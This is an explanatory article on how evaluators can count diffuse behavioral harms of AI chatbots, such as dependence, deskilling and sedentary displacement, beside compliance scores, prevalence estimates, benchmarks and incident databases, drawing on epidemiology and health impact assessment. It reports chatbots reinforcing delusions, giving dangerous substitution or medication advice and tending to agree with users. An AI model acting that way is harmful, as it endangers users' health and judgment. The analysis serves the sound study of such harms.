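# Counting diffuse behavioral harms of AI alongside headline safety metrics

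## Acute failures and diffuse behavioral harms

AI safety evaluation examines whether AI systems harm people, how often and how badly. A single product can do harm in more than one way. A chatbot may give one user a dangerous answer about what is safe to swallow. It may also be such easy company that millions of people spend a few minutes less each week with friends and family. The dangerous answer can be linked to a patient, a date and perhaps a transcript, while any damage from the lost time would appear only in population statistics.

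An *acute failure* is a harmful event with a clear time, place and victim. A *diffuse behavioral harm* arises from gradual changes in what many people do, is usually small for each person and is visible mainly in population data. A *headline safety metric* is a figure people use to publicly judge an AI system's safety, such as a policy-compliance score (how often a model's answers follow a set of rules), a count of incidents or, for a self-driving car, a crash rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between malfunctions, such as misleading advice, and systemic risks, which include effects on people's ability to make informed choices. An evaluator who wants to know a product's whole effect has to count both kinds of harm. The evaluator also has to count benefits by the same rules, because a chatbot that replaces some evenings with friends may also prompt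 a frightened person to see a doctor in time. The diffuse part of the total may turn out to be small.

Physicians documented one acute case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man decided to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the dangers of table salt. After consulting OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide from the internet instead of table salt. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed in the hospital for three weeks. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. The physicians never saw his conversation log, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

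Even without the log, an investigator in this case has a patient, a blood test, a substance and a question that anyone can put to the chatbot again. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why slower harms leave less evidence. A gradual shift in someone's confidence or reliance leaves no artifact as clear as a dangerous answer. Its cause is also harder to establish. When a user grows isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have led the user to the assistant, or both. The evaluator must also choose an outcome, a baseline and a period before measuring anything. Li and colleagues conclude that the lower visibility of these harms does not establish that their significance is either lower or high. People often ask for advice in order to change what they do, so a change in behavior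 counts as harm only once the evaluator has specified an adverse outcome and examined its link to AI use.

In *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm*, the epidemiologist Jay Varma points out that health agencies have to prepare for rare catastrophes while dealing with everyday harms, and argues that AI now requires both at once. Much of the vocabulary for counting diffuse harms comes from his field.

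### Exposure and comparator

*Exposure* is the amount, kind and duration of a person's contact with an AI system, whether or not the person chose it. The word doesn't imply harm; epidemiologists use it for vitamins as well as tobacco smoke. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from air pollution research between personal and ambient exposure. Personal exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions and shared surroundings, as when an algorithm orders a news feed, ranks patients in an emergency department or helps decide an insurance claim. Someone who has never used a chatbot may therefore still have considerable exposure to AI.

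Hours of use are a poor measure of personal exposure. Parikh and colleagues recommend that researchers also record access, choice of tools, purpose of use and degree of reliance. An hour a day spent fixing a spreadsheet is a different exposure from an hour spent talking through a divorce. They also warn that the relation between dose and effect may be nonlinear, with benefits at moderate levels of use and harms at the extremes. An evaluator who measures harm in the heaviest users therefore cannot simply assume that harm to everyone else is proportional to their use.

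An evaluator measures an AI system's effect against a *comparator*, which is either the situation without the system or a different version of it. The choice of comparator can determine whether the effect counts as a harm or a benefit. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening. If he would otherwise have phoned his sister, he has lost an hour of human company. If he would have watched television alone, he has lost none and may have benefited. A developer may prefer to compare the current chatbot with last month's version, which shows only whether the update made things worse. That comparison is often easier to run, but it leaves out any harm both versions share.

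### Individual risk and population burden

*Individual risk* is the probability that a particular person suffers a harm over a stated period. *Population burden* is the total of that harm across everyone. Most of the burden often falls on people at lower individual risk, although people tend to assume that it must fall on those at highest risk.

In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) distinguished two easily confused questions. A doctor asks why this patient has this disease now, while a public health official needs to know why this population has so much of it. Rose compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied by about the same amount within each group, but the whole London distribution was higher. A researcher who studied only Londoners might fully explain why some had higher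 blood pressure than others and still miss why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited susceptibility would separate the sick from the healthy. Something similar could happen with an AI system that nearly everybody uses in nearly the same way. Comparing users would identify the vulnerable people but could miss the system's overall effect. Evaluators would have to compare places or periods with different levels of exposure.

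Rose's next example was Down's syndrome, where a large group of mothers at low risk had more affected babies than a small group at high risk. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they accounted for 78% of births and 51% of affected babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had a risk of at least 13 per 1,000, but they accounted for only 13% of affected babies because they had about 1% of all births.

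This pattern leads to what Rose called the prevention paradox, in which a measure greatly benefits a population but offers little to each person who takes part. Seat belts were one of his examples. Most people who wear one on a given day would have come home safely without it. Later writers often use the name for the pattern itself. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, for instance, applies it to any condition in which people at low or moderate risk carry most of the burden, and cites alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for more disease than heavy drinkers because there are many more of them.

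The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for a chatbot. Suppose 100 million people use the chatbot, and over one year it causes some of them an illness they would have avoided under the comparator.

| Group | People | Added risk per person | Added cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| Ordinary users | 99 million | 0.05% | 49,500 |

A heavy user has 20 times the added risk of an ordinary user, but ordinary users account for 49,500 of the 59,500 cases, or 83%. A safeguard that halved the risk for heavy users would prevent 5,000 cases, and a small design change that cut ordinary users' risk by a tenth would prevent almost as many.

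The weak point of such a calculation is the 0.05% figure. If it were 0.01%, ordinary users would have contributed 9,900 cases, slightly fewer than the heavy users. Their added risk is also much harder to measure. If 5% of people develop the same illness every year for other reasons, a randomized trial with the customary 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to detect the heavy users' added risk, but about 3 million in each group to detect the ordinary users'. An evaluator could easily run the smaller trial, find the harm among heavy users, and leave most of the cases uncounted. Assuming a small risk for everyone else without evidence would be as bad a mistake, because almost any guess gives a large total when multiplied by 99 million.

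The paradox does not hold for every disease either. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, tested it on a group of people followed for 29 years. It held there, since most dementia cases came from people at normal risk and most people at high risk never developed dementia. But *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, notes that when many cases arise in a high-risk group, concentrating on that group can be more efficient. Which pattern fits an AI harm has to be measured, and it may well differ from one harm to the next.

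### Mild, delayed and uncertain harms

"Diffuse" describes how a harm is spread over people, not how severe it is. A diffuse harm usually changes each person's risk only slightly, but the outcome itself can be death. Each of the 49,500 cases in the table could have been fatal. Rose gave a real example, a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications occurred in only about one patient in 1,000 each year. A doctor with a few dozen patients on the drug would probably never have noticed the harm. Small reductions in each person's risk can also add up across a population. Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimeters of mercury would correspond to about 30% fewer deaths attributable to blood pressure.

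A delayed harm need not be diffuse either. The man who ate bromide took three months to fall ill, but his case is still an acute failure with one victim and one traceable cause. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a 14-year-old talked with a companion chatbot for several months before dying by suicide. The study observes that a conversation as a whole can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. The harm built up gradually, but it happened to one person, and his death is an identifiable event. Jiao and colleagues recorded it as a loss of life and, on a separate scale for population-level harm, as damage to public health. An evaluation can include one event in both its acute and diffuse parts, provided it does not count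 the same death twice. Diffuse effects can also begin immediately, since a single model update can alter the exposure of millions of people.

Whether a harm is acute or diffuse also doesn't determine how certain its cause is. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a July 2026 suit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported a suit by the family of a woman who died after, they allege, the chatbot coached her off her epilepsy medicine. Both complaints describe acute failures, with a named product and a particular victim, but the parties dispute what caused the injury. By contrast, nobody can prove from a single lung tumor that cigarettes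 caused it, yet the effect of smoking on lung cancer in populations is beyond serious doubt. Researchers could establish that effect, as Rose noted, partly because the groups they studied happened to contain about as many smokers as non-smokers.

### Dependence, deskilling and sedentary displacement

*Dependence* is reliance on an AI system that a person finds hard to reduce and that impairs other parts of life. Heavy use alone does not qualify, so a translator who works with a chatbot all day but can easily stop is not dependent on it. The suspected cycle begins when a lonely or anxious person finds a chatbot that is always available and usually agreeable. The relief brings the person back. Other relationships get less time and weaken, which makes the chatbot more attractive. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes a similar feedback loop, in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's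 biases deepen the perceived relationship and increase isolation.

*Deskilling* is losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because an AI system does the task and the person practices it less. The harm comes later, when the system is unavailable or wrong and the person cannot do the work or spot the mistake. If nobody needs the ability any more, losing it may do very little harm.

*Sedentary displacement* occurs when a technology makes physical activity unnecessary and people spend that time inactive instead. A cheap driverless taxi, for example, can replace a ten-minute walk to the station. The passenger gets a little less exercise each day, which over years slightly raises their risk of disease. The effect depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled, since someone who would have driven has not lost a walk.

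### The order of the evaluator's work

Before looking at results, the evaluator chooses which harms and matching benefits to assess, so that the selection does not favor those that were easiest to measure or looked most alarming. The evaluator then estimates how many people the system affects, and by how much, relative to a stated comparator. Because the results come in different units, such as hours of company, missed tumors, kilometers walked and deaths, the evaluator converts them into a common unit where the evidence allows, most often healthy years lost. The next step is to weigh diffuse harms against severe failures. Arithmetic alone cannot settle this, since philosophers dispute whether many small harms can add up to outweigh a grave harm to a few people. Finally, the evaluator reports the estimates and their ranges beside the headline safety metric, along with a list of the harms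 that no one has yet measured.

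## What AI safety metrics count and leave out

Every safety figure has a unit, the thing counted, and most have a denominator, the total that the count is divided by. Together these determine what an evaluator can conclude from the figure. A crash rate, for example, is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. An evaluator can use it to compare two fleets of cars on similar roads, but not to find out whether the passengers now walk less. The figures that developers and researchers publish about chatbots have similar limits.

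| Metric | What it counts | What it is divided by | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-compliance score | Replies that follow the developer's policy | All replies in a set of difficult test conversations | Which of two models breaks the policy more often in the same test |
| Weekly prevalence estimate | Users whose conversations show certain signs | Users active that week | Roughly how common such conversations are |
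| Incident count | Harmful events that someone reported | Usually nothing | That a kind of harm occurs, or that someone alleges it |

### Scores from simulated conversations

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's safety tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August. One test measures emotional reliance, by which OpenAI means signs that a user is becoming attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A simulated user talks with the model over many turns, and the conversation changes depending on the model's replies. OpenAI made the simulated users adversarial and built the test around cases that its existing models handled poorly. The score is the share of the model's messages that do not violate OpenAI's safety policies. GPT-5.6 Sol,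 the larger of the two new models, scored 0.961, compared with 0.989 for the model it replaced.

Violating messages therefore more than tripled, from 1.1% to 3.9% of the total. OpenAI nevertheless describes the two models as largely comparable on these tests and calls only the drop in the self-harm score, from 0.967 to 0.901, statistically significant. By a rough calculation, if every message were an independent trial, the drop in the emotional reliance score would reach the usual 5% significance level with about 240 messages per model, and the self-harm drop with about 110. But messages from the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so even a test with thousands of messages may carry no more information than a couple of hundred independent ones, which could explain why only the self-harm drop was significant.

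Earlier scores are another reason for caution. The first version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.965, and its May and June updates scored 0.988 and 0.989, so the August result is close to ChatGPT's level only months earlier. OpenAI also tested the new model in online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

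The 3.9% is a share of the model's replies, so even a perfectly precise score could not yield a number of dependent users. Multiplying it by ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, for example, would not show that 39 million people were dependent on ChatGPT. The score doesn't give the share of conversations with a bad reply either. If each test conversation contained 20 replies from the model, 3.9% could mean that every reply was bad in 3.9% of conversations, or that exactly one reply was bad in 78% of them. The test conversations are also deliberately unusual, and OpenAI warns in the card that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

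To estimate how much dependence policy violations cause, the evaluator would need to know how many people have conversations of this kind, how often the model violates the policy in them, and how much a violation raises a person's chance of becoming dependent relative to the comparator. The simulated conversations provide none of these figures, and the last one requires evidence about people.

The policy may also miss what makes someone dependent, so a chatbot's compliance score can be a poor guide to how dependent its users are. A chatbot could comply in every message by telling a lonely man to ring his friends whenever he mentions them, yet he might still talk to it for six hours a day because it is patient and available at three in the morning. Another user might receive a reply that clearly violates the policy, find it silly and close the app.

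The score is most useful for comparing versions of a model. OpenAI gives different models the same test, so a large, statistically significant drop is a reason to look for a fault before more people use the new version. But this comparison misses any harm that all the versions share. Evaluators also cannot safely build a long trend from scores in successive system cards, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and datasets over time and warns against comparing results across cards.

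OpenAI has since broadened the range of conversations it tests. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark of realistic mental health conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI acknowledges that most earlier evaluations in this area concentrated on emergencies. People also ask chatbots about everyday stress, a difficult relationship or how to support a friend, and one would expect diffuse harms to arise in ordinary conversations like these. The benchmark appears beside the simulated-user tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, and again in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later that month. Its conversations are closer to ordinary ones, but it still grades the model's answers and does not measure what users do afterwards.

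### Estimates of how many users show signs of distress

In its card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that measurements of live use can signal how common a risk is, while tests before release are closer to a "worst case". A year before the October 2026 card, the company had published some measurements of the first kind. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates for a typical week:

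| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure, since it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

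These figures are percentages of users, which makes them much more useful to an evaluator than a compliance score. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% was about 560,000. The estimates describe ChatGPT in October 2025. OpenAI warned then that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved and its users' behavior shifted, and it has changed the model several times since. Multiplying the old percentages by today's larger user base would therefore not give a current estimate.

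Rare conditions are also hard to count, because even a low rate of false alarms can make the total misleading. OpenAI notes that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. In a hypothetical case, 0.10% of users are really attached in the way OpenAI describes, and the system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of users, one and a half times the true share, and nearly half of those flagged would be false alarms.

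Adding the three percentages would overcount the people affected, because some users showed more than one sign. A weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. A steady 0.15% could be the same 1.2 million people every week, which would suggest a lasting problem for each of them, or a different 1.2 million each week, which would suggest brief episodes spread over far more people. The two cases would lead to very different estimates of healthy years lost.

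More importantly, a count of people in distress doesn't show how many of them were distressed by ChatGPT. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who were already ill. Some of them may have come to the chatbot for help and received it. The estimate of emotional attachment is a little different, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. It is probably the closest published figure to a count of dependence, but it records only possible signs of attachment in conversations. Dependence also requires that a user finds it hard to cut down and that other parts of their life suffer, and the estimate doesn't establish either.

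OpenAI also estimated that an update had reduced undesired responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80% in live traffic, but it gave no starting rate. A fall from 10% to 2% and a fall from 1% to 0.2% are both reductions of 80%, but the first prevents ten times as many undesired responses. Which responses count as undesired is also somewhat uncertain. Clinicians who rated the model's answers in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

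### Independent tests of model behavior

A developer that writes the policy, builds the test and grades the result has obvious opportunities to favor itself. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. It tested 77 variants of models from several American and Chinese developers, using 157 simulated users and more than 50,000 conversations. Automated judges checked for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

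Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models including GPT-4o. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task, for instance by helping to write a farewell note.

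Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, which allows a much cleaner comparison than real conversations do, because no two real users have the same conversation. It used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, to make the simulated users more realistic, and it released its transcripts and judging results so others can check its work. It tested both the versions that software developers use and the apps that most people use. The apps showed banners with sources of help but were otherwise not generally safer. Evaluators can rely on the results to compare how models behave in a crisis, but crises are mostly acute, and the 14 behaviors tested do not cover the slow growth of dependence or the loss of a skill.

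*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, comes closer to the subject of diffuse harm. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, combined 809 measures from 26 benchmarks, covering areas such as learning, social relationships, physical health and personal finances. Each measure describes a behavior, labeled beneficial or harmful, that an automated judge can look for in a conversation. The team then ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models.

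The models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of the tests for them, but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. Scores were lowest on both measures in learning and skill development, at 45.9% and only 16.3%. Guiding a student toward their own solution counts as desirable there, while doing the work for the student does not. The models differed far more in how often they avoided undesirable behavior, with a spread of 38.6 percentage points, than in how often they showed desirable behavior, with a spread of 15.9 points.

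Measuring benefits and harms together is a clear advance on compliance scores, which record only the absence of something bad. The 16.3% means that a chatbot usually did things that the benchmark's contributors, drawing on published research and expert judgment, expect to be bad for learning. It doesn't estimate deskilling, because whether a person loses an ability depends on how often they ask, whether they practice elsewhere, and whether they wanted to learn. Someone who fills in a customs form once in their life, for example, loses very little when a chatbot does it for them.

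The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. The majority of human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.667, which implies that about half the cases would have matched by chance. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also found that the models' rankings shifted with the benchmark, the age of the simulated users and the weight given to each measure, so a company could probably find a weighting that favored its own model.

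Tests with simulated users can miss the changes in habit that an evaluator of diffuse harms wants to measure, because simulated users do not change their habits in response to the product as real users do. Cigarette testing had a similar flaw. For decades manufacturers measured tar with machines that smoked every cigarette in a standard way, and "light" cigarettes did well. But smokers drew harder on them, took more puffs or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, so they inhaled far more tar than the machines had measured.

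### Incident databases

Incident databases record real events, so they avoid the problem of simulated users. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI systems, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news. Both depend heavily on journalists, so they are likely to include an event if it is dramatic and recent and has a victim whom a reporter can name.

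That makes the databases good at revealing acute failures nobody had thought to test for. A developer might never have written a test about replacements for table salt before physicians published the case of the man who ate sodium bromide. But an incident count usually has no denominator. If the number of reports doubles in a year, the cause may be a more dangerous product, twice as many users, or editors' growing interest in the topic. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with voluntary reports of side effects, so they use them to find possible dangers, not to calculate how often those dangers occur. The 1,331 incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues studied can likewise show what kinds of harm people report, but not a child's risk of suffering one.

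Diffuse harms hardly appear in incident databases, which depend on news coverage. No newspaper will report that a woman saw her sister slightly less often this year, or that a junior accountant never quite learned to spot an odd-looking balance sheet. Even if the same thing happened to ten million people, the number of recorded incidents might still be zero. Most benefits are missing too, because a person who saw a doctor in time and recovered has not had an incident. Subtracting recorded benefits from recorded harms would therefore mostly measure what the press tends to report.

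### How much attention researchers and companies pay

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that these gaps reflect a wider neglect of deskilling and addiction, though they might instead be an accident of which metrics are well known. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety in some form, but they found only 10 on threats to cognition and mental health. From 2022 to 2025, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

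The number 10 depends on the words Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for. Their published list for deskilling contains only "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the search could easily miss a paper on students who learn less when a chatbot helps them. The list for addiction includes "over-reliance" and "dependence", but not "loneliness", "companion" or "attachment". The terms for the large topics are much broader. A search for "factual" or "honest" will pick up many papers by researchers who only wanted a more accurate model and may never have thought of their work as safety research. Chalkidis and Søgaard used more specific terms for some topics when they searched the papers, but got too many results to check by hand. They say they care about the general trend, not the precise numbers.

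The trend would hold even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers. The true number would then be 100, which is still only 0.6% of the papers and about 5% of those on safety. The choice of conferences matters more, because researchers who study people tend to publish elsewhere. Several of the deskilling studies that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite come from medical journals or from conferences on how people use computers. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog post, describes a review in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* that found 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. Research as a whole has therefore neglected the subject less than machine learning conferences have. Even so, according to the post, the reviewers concluded that nobody knows how often many of these harms occur.

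Chalkidis and Søgaard also examined the technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, this time checking by hand whether each keyword had the relevant meaning. They concluded that companies had paid little attention to how over-reliance on AI affects thinking and mental health. The last OpenAI document they examined, however, was the original GPT-5 card from August 2025. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, OpenAI noted that the original card had already mentioned work on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests, as it confirmed in its GPT-5.1 card. By October 2026, its cards also included MentalHealthBench.

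The audit's account is therefore out of date on mental health, at least at OpenAI, but it remains more accurate on deskilling. OpenAI's August 2026 card reports tests of disallowed content, mental health, resistance to manipulation, medical answers, factual errors and dangerous capabilities, but none of whether the model helps people keep or acquire a skill.

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations for the neglect, which they say rest heavily on their own perception. The first is that companies give priority to harms that the law already covers. This is plausible for hate speech and illegal content, but it does less to explain why OpenAI began testing for help with biological weapons under its own Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for severe risks, before European rules for general-purpose models took effect. China may soon provide a better test, because its regulators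 announced measures in 2026 on AI that imitates human company, including limits on usage time and assessments of mental risk. If companies do focus on the harms that the law covers, Chinese developers should start to publish more about dependence than their competitors elsewhere.

Commercial incentives are another of the five explanations. A company that earns money from use has little reason to discourage it, yet OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance. Lawsuits and bad publicity may have changed the incentives, but allowing for that makes the explanation hard to refute. It does fit one detail of OpenAI's test, which penalizes messages that violate a policy but not a product that takes up four hours of someone's day.

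Two more explanations are that some harms are easier to identify and that researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress. These are hard to separate, and the order of events since 2025 supports both. OpenAI first tested for suicidal and psychotic conversations, where a clinician can point to a bad reply, and for the kinds of emotional reliance that are visible in a message. Skill loss, which may leave no trace in any single conversation, is still missing from its August card. But ImpactBench tests at least some of the relevant behavior, which suggests that difficulty does not fully explain the omission.

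The last explanation is that industry has captured academic research, so universities study what companies study. Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar pattern at a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes critics of the industry. The capture could extend even to that conference, or the pattern may have another cause. For example, many computer scientists have no training in running studies on people and would probably avoid the subject even if no company had funded them. Comparing researchers with and without industry funding could help separate these possibilities, but *Brainrot* does not include such a comparison.

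### Whether diffuse harms belong under "safety"

Chalkidis and Søgaard want developers and researchers to treat deskilling and addiction as safety risks. Others may accept that these harms exist but prefer to keep the word "safety" for sudden or severe ones. The choice matters in practice because developers test for safety before a release and the public expects an explanation when a safety score gets worse. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite the political scientist Deborah Stone to argue that defining a problem is a political act, since it influences what gets attention.

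OpenAI's practice gives some support to widening the term. After OpenAI added self-harm and emotional reliance to its standard tests, it had to report and explain the August declines. The label did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model with a significantly worse self-harm score, but it let outsiders see the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides an international precedent by including systemic risks.

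Counting mild harms as safety problems could draw attention away from grave ones. A developer with a limited budget might choose to improve how its chatbot suggests a break, which is cheap and easy to advertise, rather than study whether the model could help someone build a weapon. If both results were averaged, progress on the first could hide a decline in the second. This is a strong argument against a single safety score, but a weaker one against measuring both. OpenAI includes both an assessment of severe risks and tests of emotional reliance in its August card, and keeps them separate.

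A harder problem is that people usually want less of whatever they call unsafe, while many of the habits behind diffuse harms also bring benefits. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that assistants should sometimes ask questions instead of giving an answer, so that users keep practicing their own judgment. When they gave a model a short instruction to do this and asked it for a recipe, it responded with questions for the user to think about. This could help some people learn to cook, but it would delay others who only want the recipe. They also suggest enforced time limits for vulnerable heavy users, which might protect a dependent teenager but could also cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to that night. They acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether such measures work.

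Archiwaranguprok and colleagues largely avoid the argument over the word by measuring "impact" and "human flourishing". These terms suit an evaluator who has to count benefits as well as harms. They may also give developers less reason to act, because a company can describe a poor flourishing score as a matter of taste but could hardly say that about a poor safety score.

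## Choosing which harms to assess

A general-purpose chatbot can change how people work, learn, exercise, spend their evenings and decide when to see a doctor. No evaluator can measure all of that. Public health officials have long faced the same problem with highways, housing and oil drilling, and they use *health impact assessment* (HIA) to predict how a policy, project or technology will change a population's health and whom it will affect.

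### The steps of an assessment

Guides divide the procedure into four to nine steps, but the World Health Organization (WHO), in *Health impact assessment (HIA) methods*, sees no significant difference between the methods. The table follows the six steps in the National Research Council's *Improving Health in the United States* (2011), a report by an American expert committee.

| Step | Question | Input | Output |
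|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Is an assessment worth doing? | The proposal, the date of the decision, and the staff and time available | A decision to proceed or stop, with reasons |
| Scoping | Which effects, people and alternatives should it cover? | Early literature searches, expert opinion and public concerns | A written plan, including which effects the team left out and why |
| Appraisal | How would each alternative change health, and whose? | Data on current health, research on causes, models and interviews | A description of each harm and benefit, with its uncertainty |
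| Recommendations | What would reduce the harms or increase the benefits? | The appraisal, evidence on remedies, and the limits of the decision-maker's powers | Proposed changes, and who could make them |
| Reporting | What do decision-makers and the public need to know? | The findings of every earlier step | A public report of methods, results and limitations |
| Monitoring | Did anyone adopt the changes, and were the predictions right? | Data from after the decision | A check on the recommendations, the predictions and the assessment itself |

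Screening can end a health impact assessment (HIA) early. WHO's *Health Impact Assessment Toolkit for Cities* (2005) advises against an HIA if the effects are negligible or already well known, or if the proposal is not negotiable. *A New Framework for Monitoring and Evaluating Health Impact Assessment* says a study should not be called an HIA if it is unlikely to influence a current decision. "Is this chatbot bad for people?" is therefore too vague a question for an HIA. The evaluator needs a pending decision, such as whether to release a model, change a default setting or buy the product for a school.

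### Boston's public transport cuts

In January 2012 the authority that runs Boston's public transport faced a projected deficit of $161 million and proposed two ways to close it. One would have raised fares by 43%, and the other would have raised them by 35% but cut more services. In *A Health Impact Assessment of Proposed Public Transportation Service Cuts*, James, Ito and colleagues (2014) describe the assessment they completed in about eight weeks, mainly for the state legislature. They compared the proposals with full service.

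James and colleagues quantified seven pathways: time and fuel spent in traffic, air pollution, physical activity, crashes, access to health care, carbon dioxide emissions and noise. Most of the calculations began with a transport model that regional planners had used to estimate how many people would switch to driving. For physical activity, they assumed that each of these people would walk 8 minutes less per weekday, and used a WHO calculator to estimate the resulting deaths. For crashes, they multiplied the extra miles driven by the state's death rate per mile. For access to health care, they mapped clinics, bus routes and households without cars.

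| Predicted effect | Fares up 43% | Fares up 35%, deeper service cuts |
|---|---|---|
| People switching to driving | 30,400 | 48,600 |
| Deaths per year from less walking | 9 | 14 |
| Deaths per year from crashes | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| Deaths per year from air pollution | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Households losing access to basic health care | 550 | 2,200 |
| People newly exposed to noise above 60 decibels | 500 | 2,000 |
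| Total cost per year | $272.1 million | $386.9 million |

About nine in ten of the predicted deaths came from less walking. An official who looked only at crashes would have expected roughly one extra death a year under either plan and missed most of the harm. But the larger figure depends on more assumptions, because nobody can identify the nine people who died because they walked less.

James and colleagues emphasized that the total costs exceeded the deficit, but time and fuel made up more than half of each total. Under the first plan, the costs of crashes, air pollution and lost walking came to $110 million, less than the deficit. The comparison also leaves out what taxpayers or others would have paid to keep the full service running.

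The team released its report on March 13, 2012, the day before the last public hearing. In April the authority chose a third plan, with a 23% fare increase, modest cuts and more money from the state. James and colleagues believe that their work contributed to this decision, and it may well have, but the cuts were already controversial. To measure the HIA's influence, someone would have had to interview the decision-makers before and after it.

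### From product feature to health outcome

According to WHO's 2005 toolkit, directly predicting a proposal's effect on disease is difficult, if not impossible. The toolkit recommends asking how the proposal changes things that influence health, such as income, exercise and social contact, and then how those changes affect health. With a chatbot, the intermediate step is usually a change in people's behavior.

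Suppose a developer plans to release a general-purpose chatbot to 100 million people and can still change its default settings. The evaluator might begin by investigating the pathways below. They are hypotheses, and each could bring benefits as well as harms.

| Product feature | Changed behavior | Possible harm | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is available all night and remembers past conversations | People talk to it when they might have called a friend or sat alone | Dependence, loneliness, depression | Support when nobody else is awake |
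| It writes, calculates and plans | People practice these tasks less | Deskilling | Time saved, and work that someone could not otherwise do |
| It answers health questions at once | People see a doctor later, or sooner | Delayed treatment | Earlier treatment, fewer needless visits |
| It handles errands from the sofa | People make fewer trips on foot | Sedentary displacement | Free time, some of which may go to exercise |
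| It tends to agree with the user | People check their plans with others less often | Worse decisions, family conflict | Confidence to take a sensible step |

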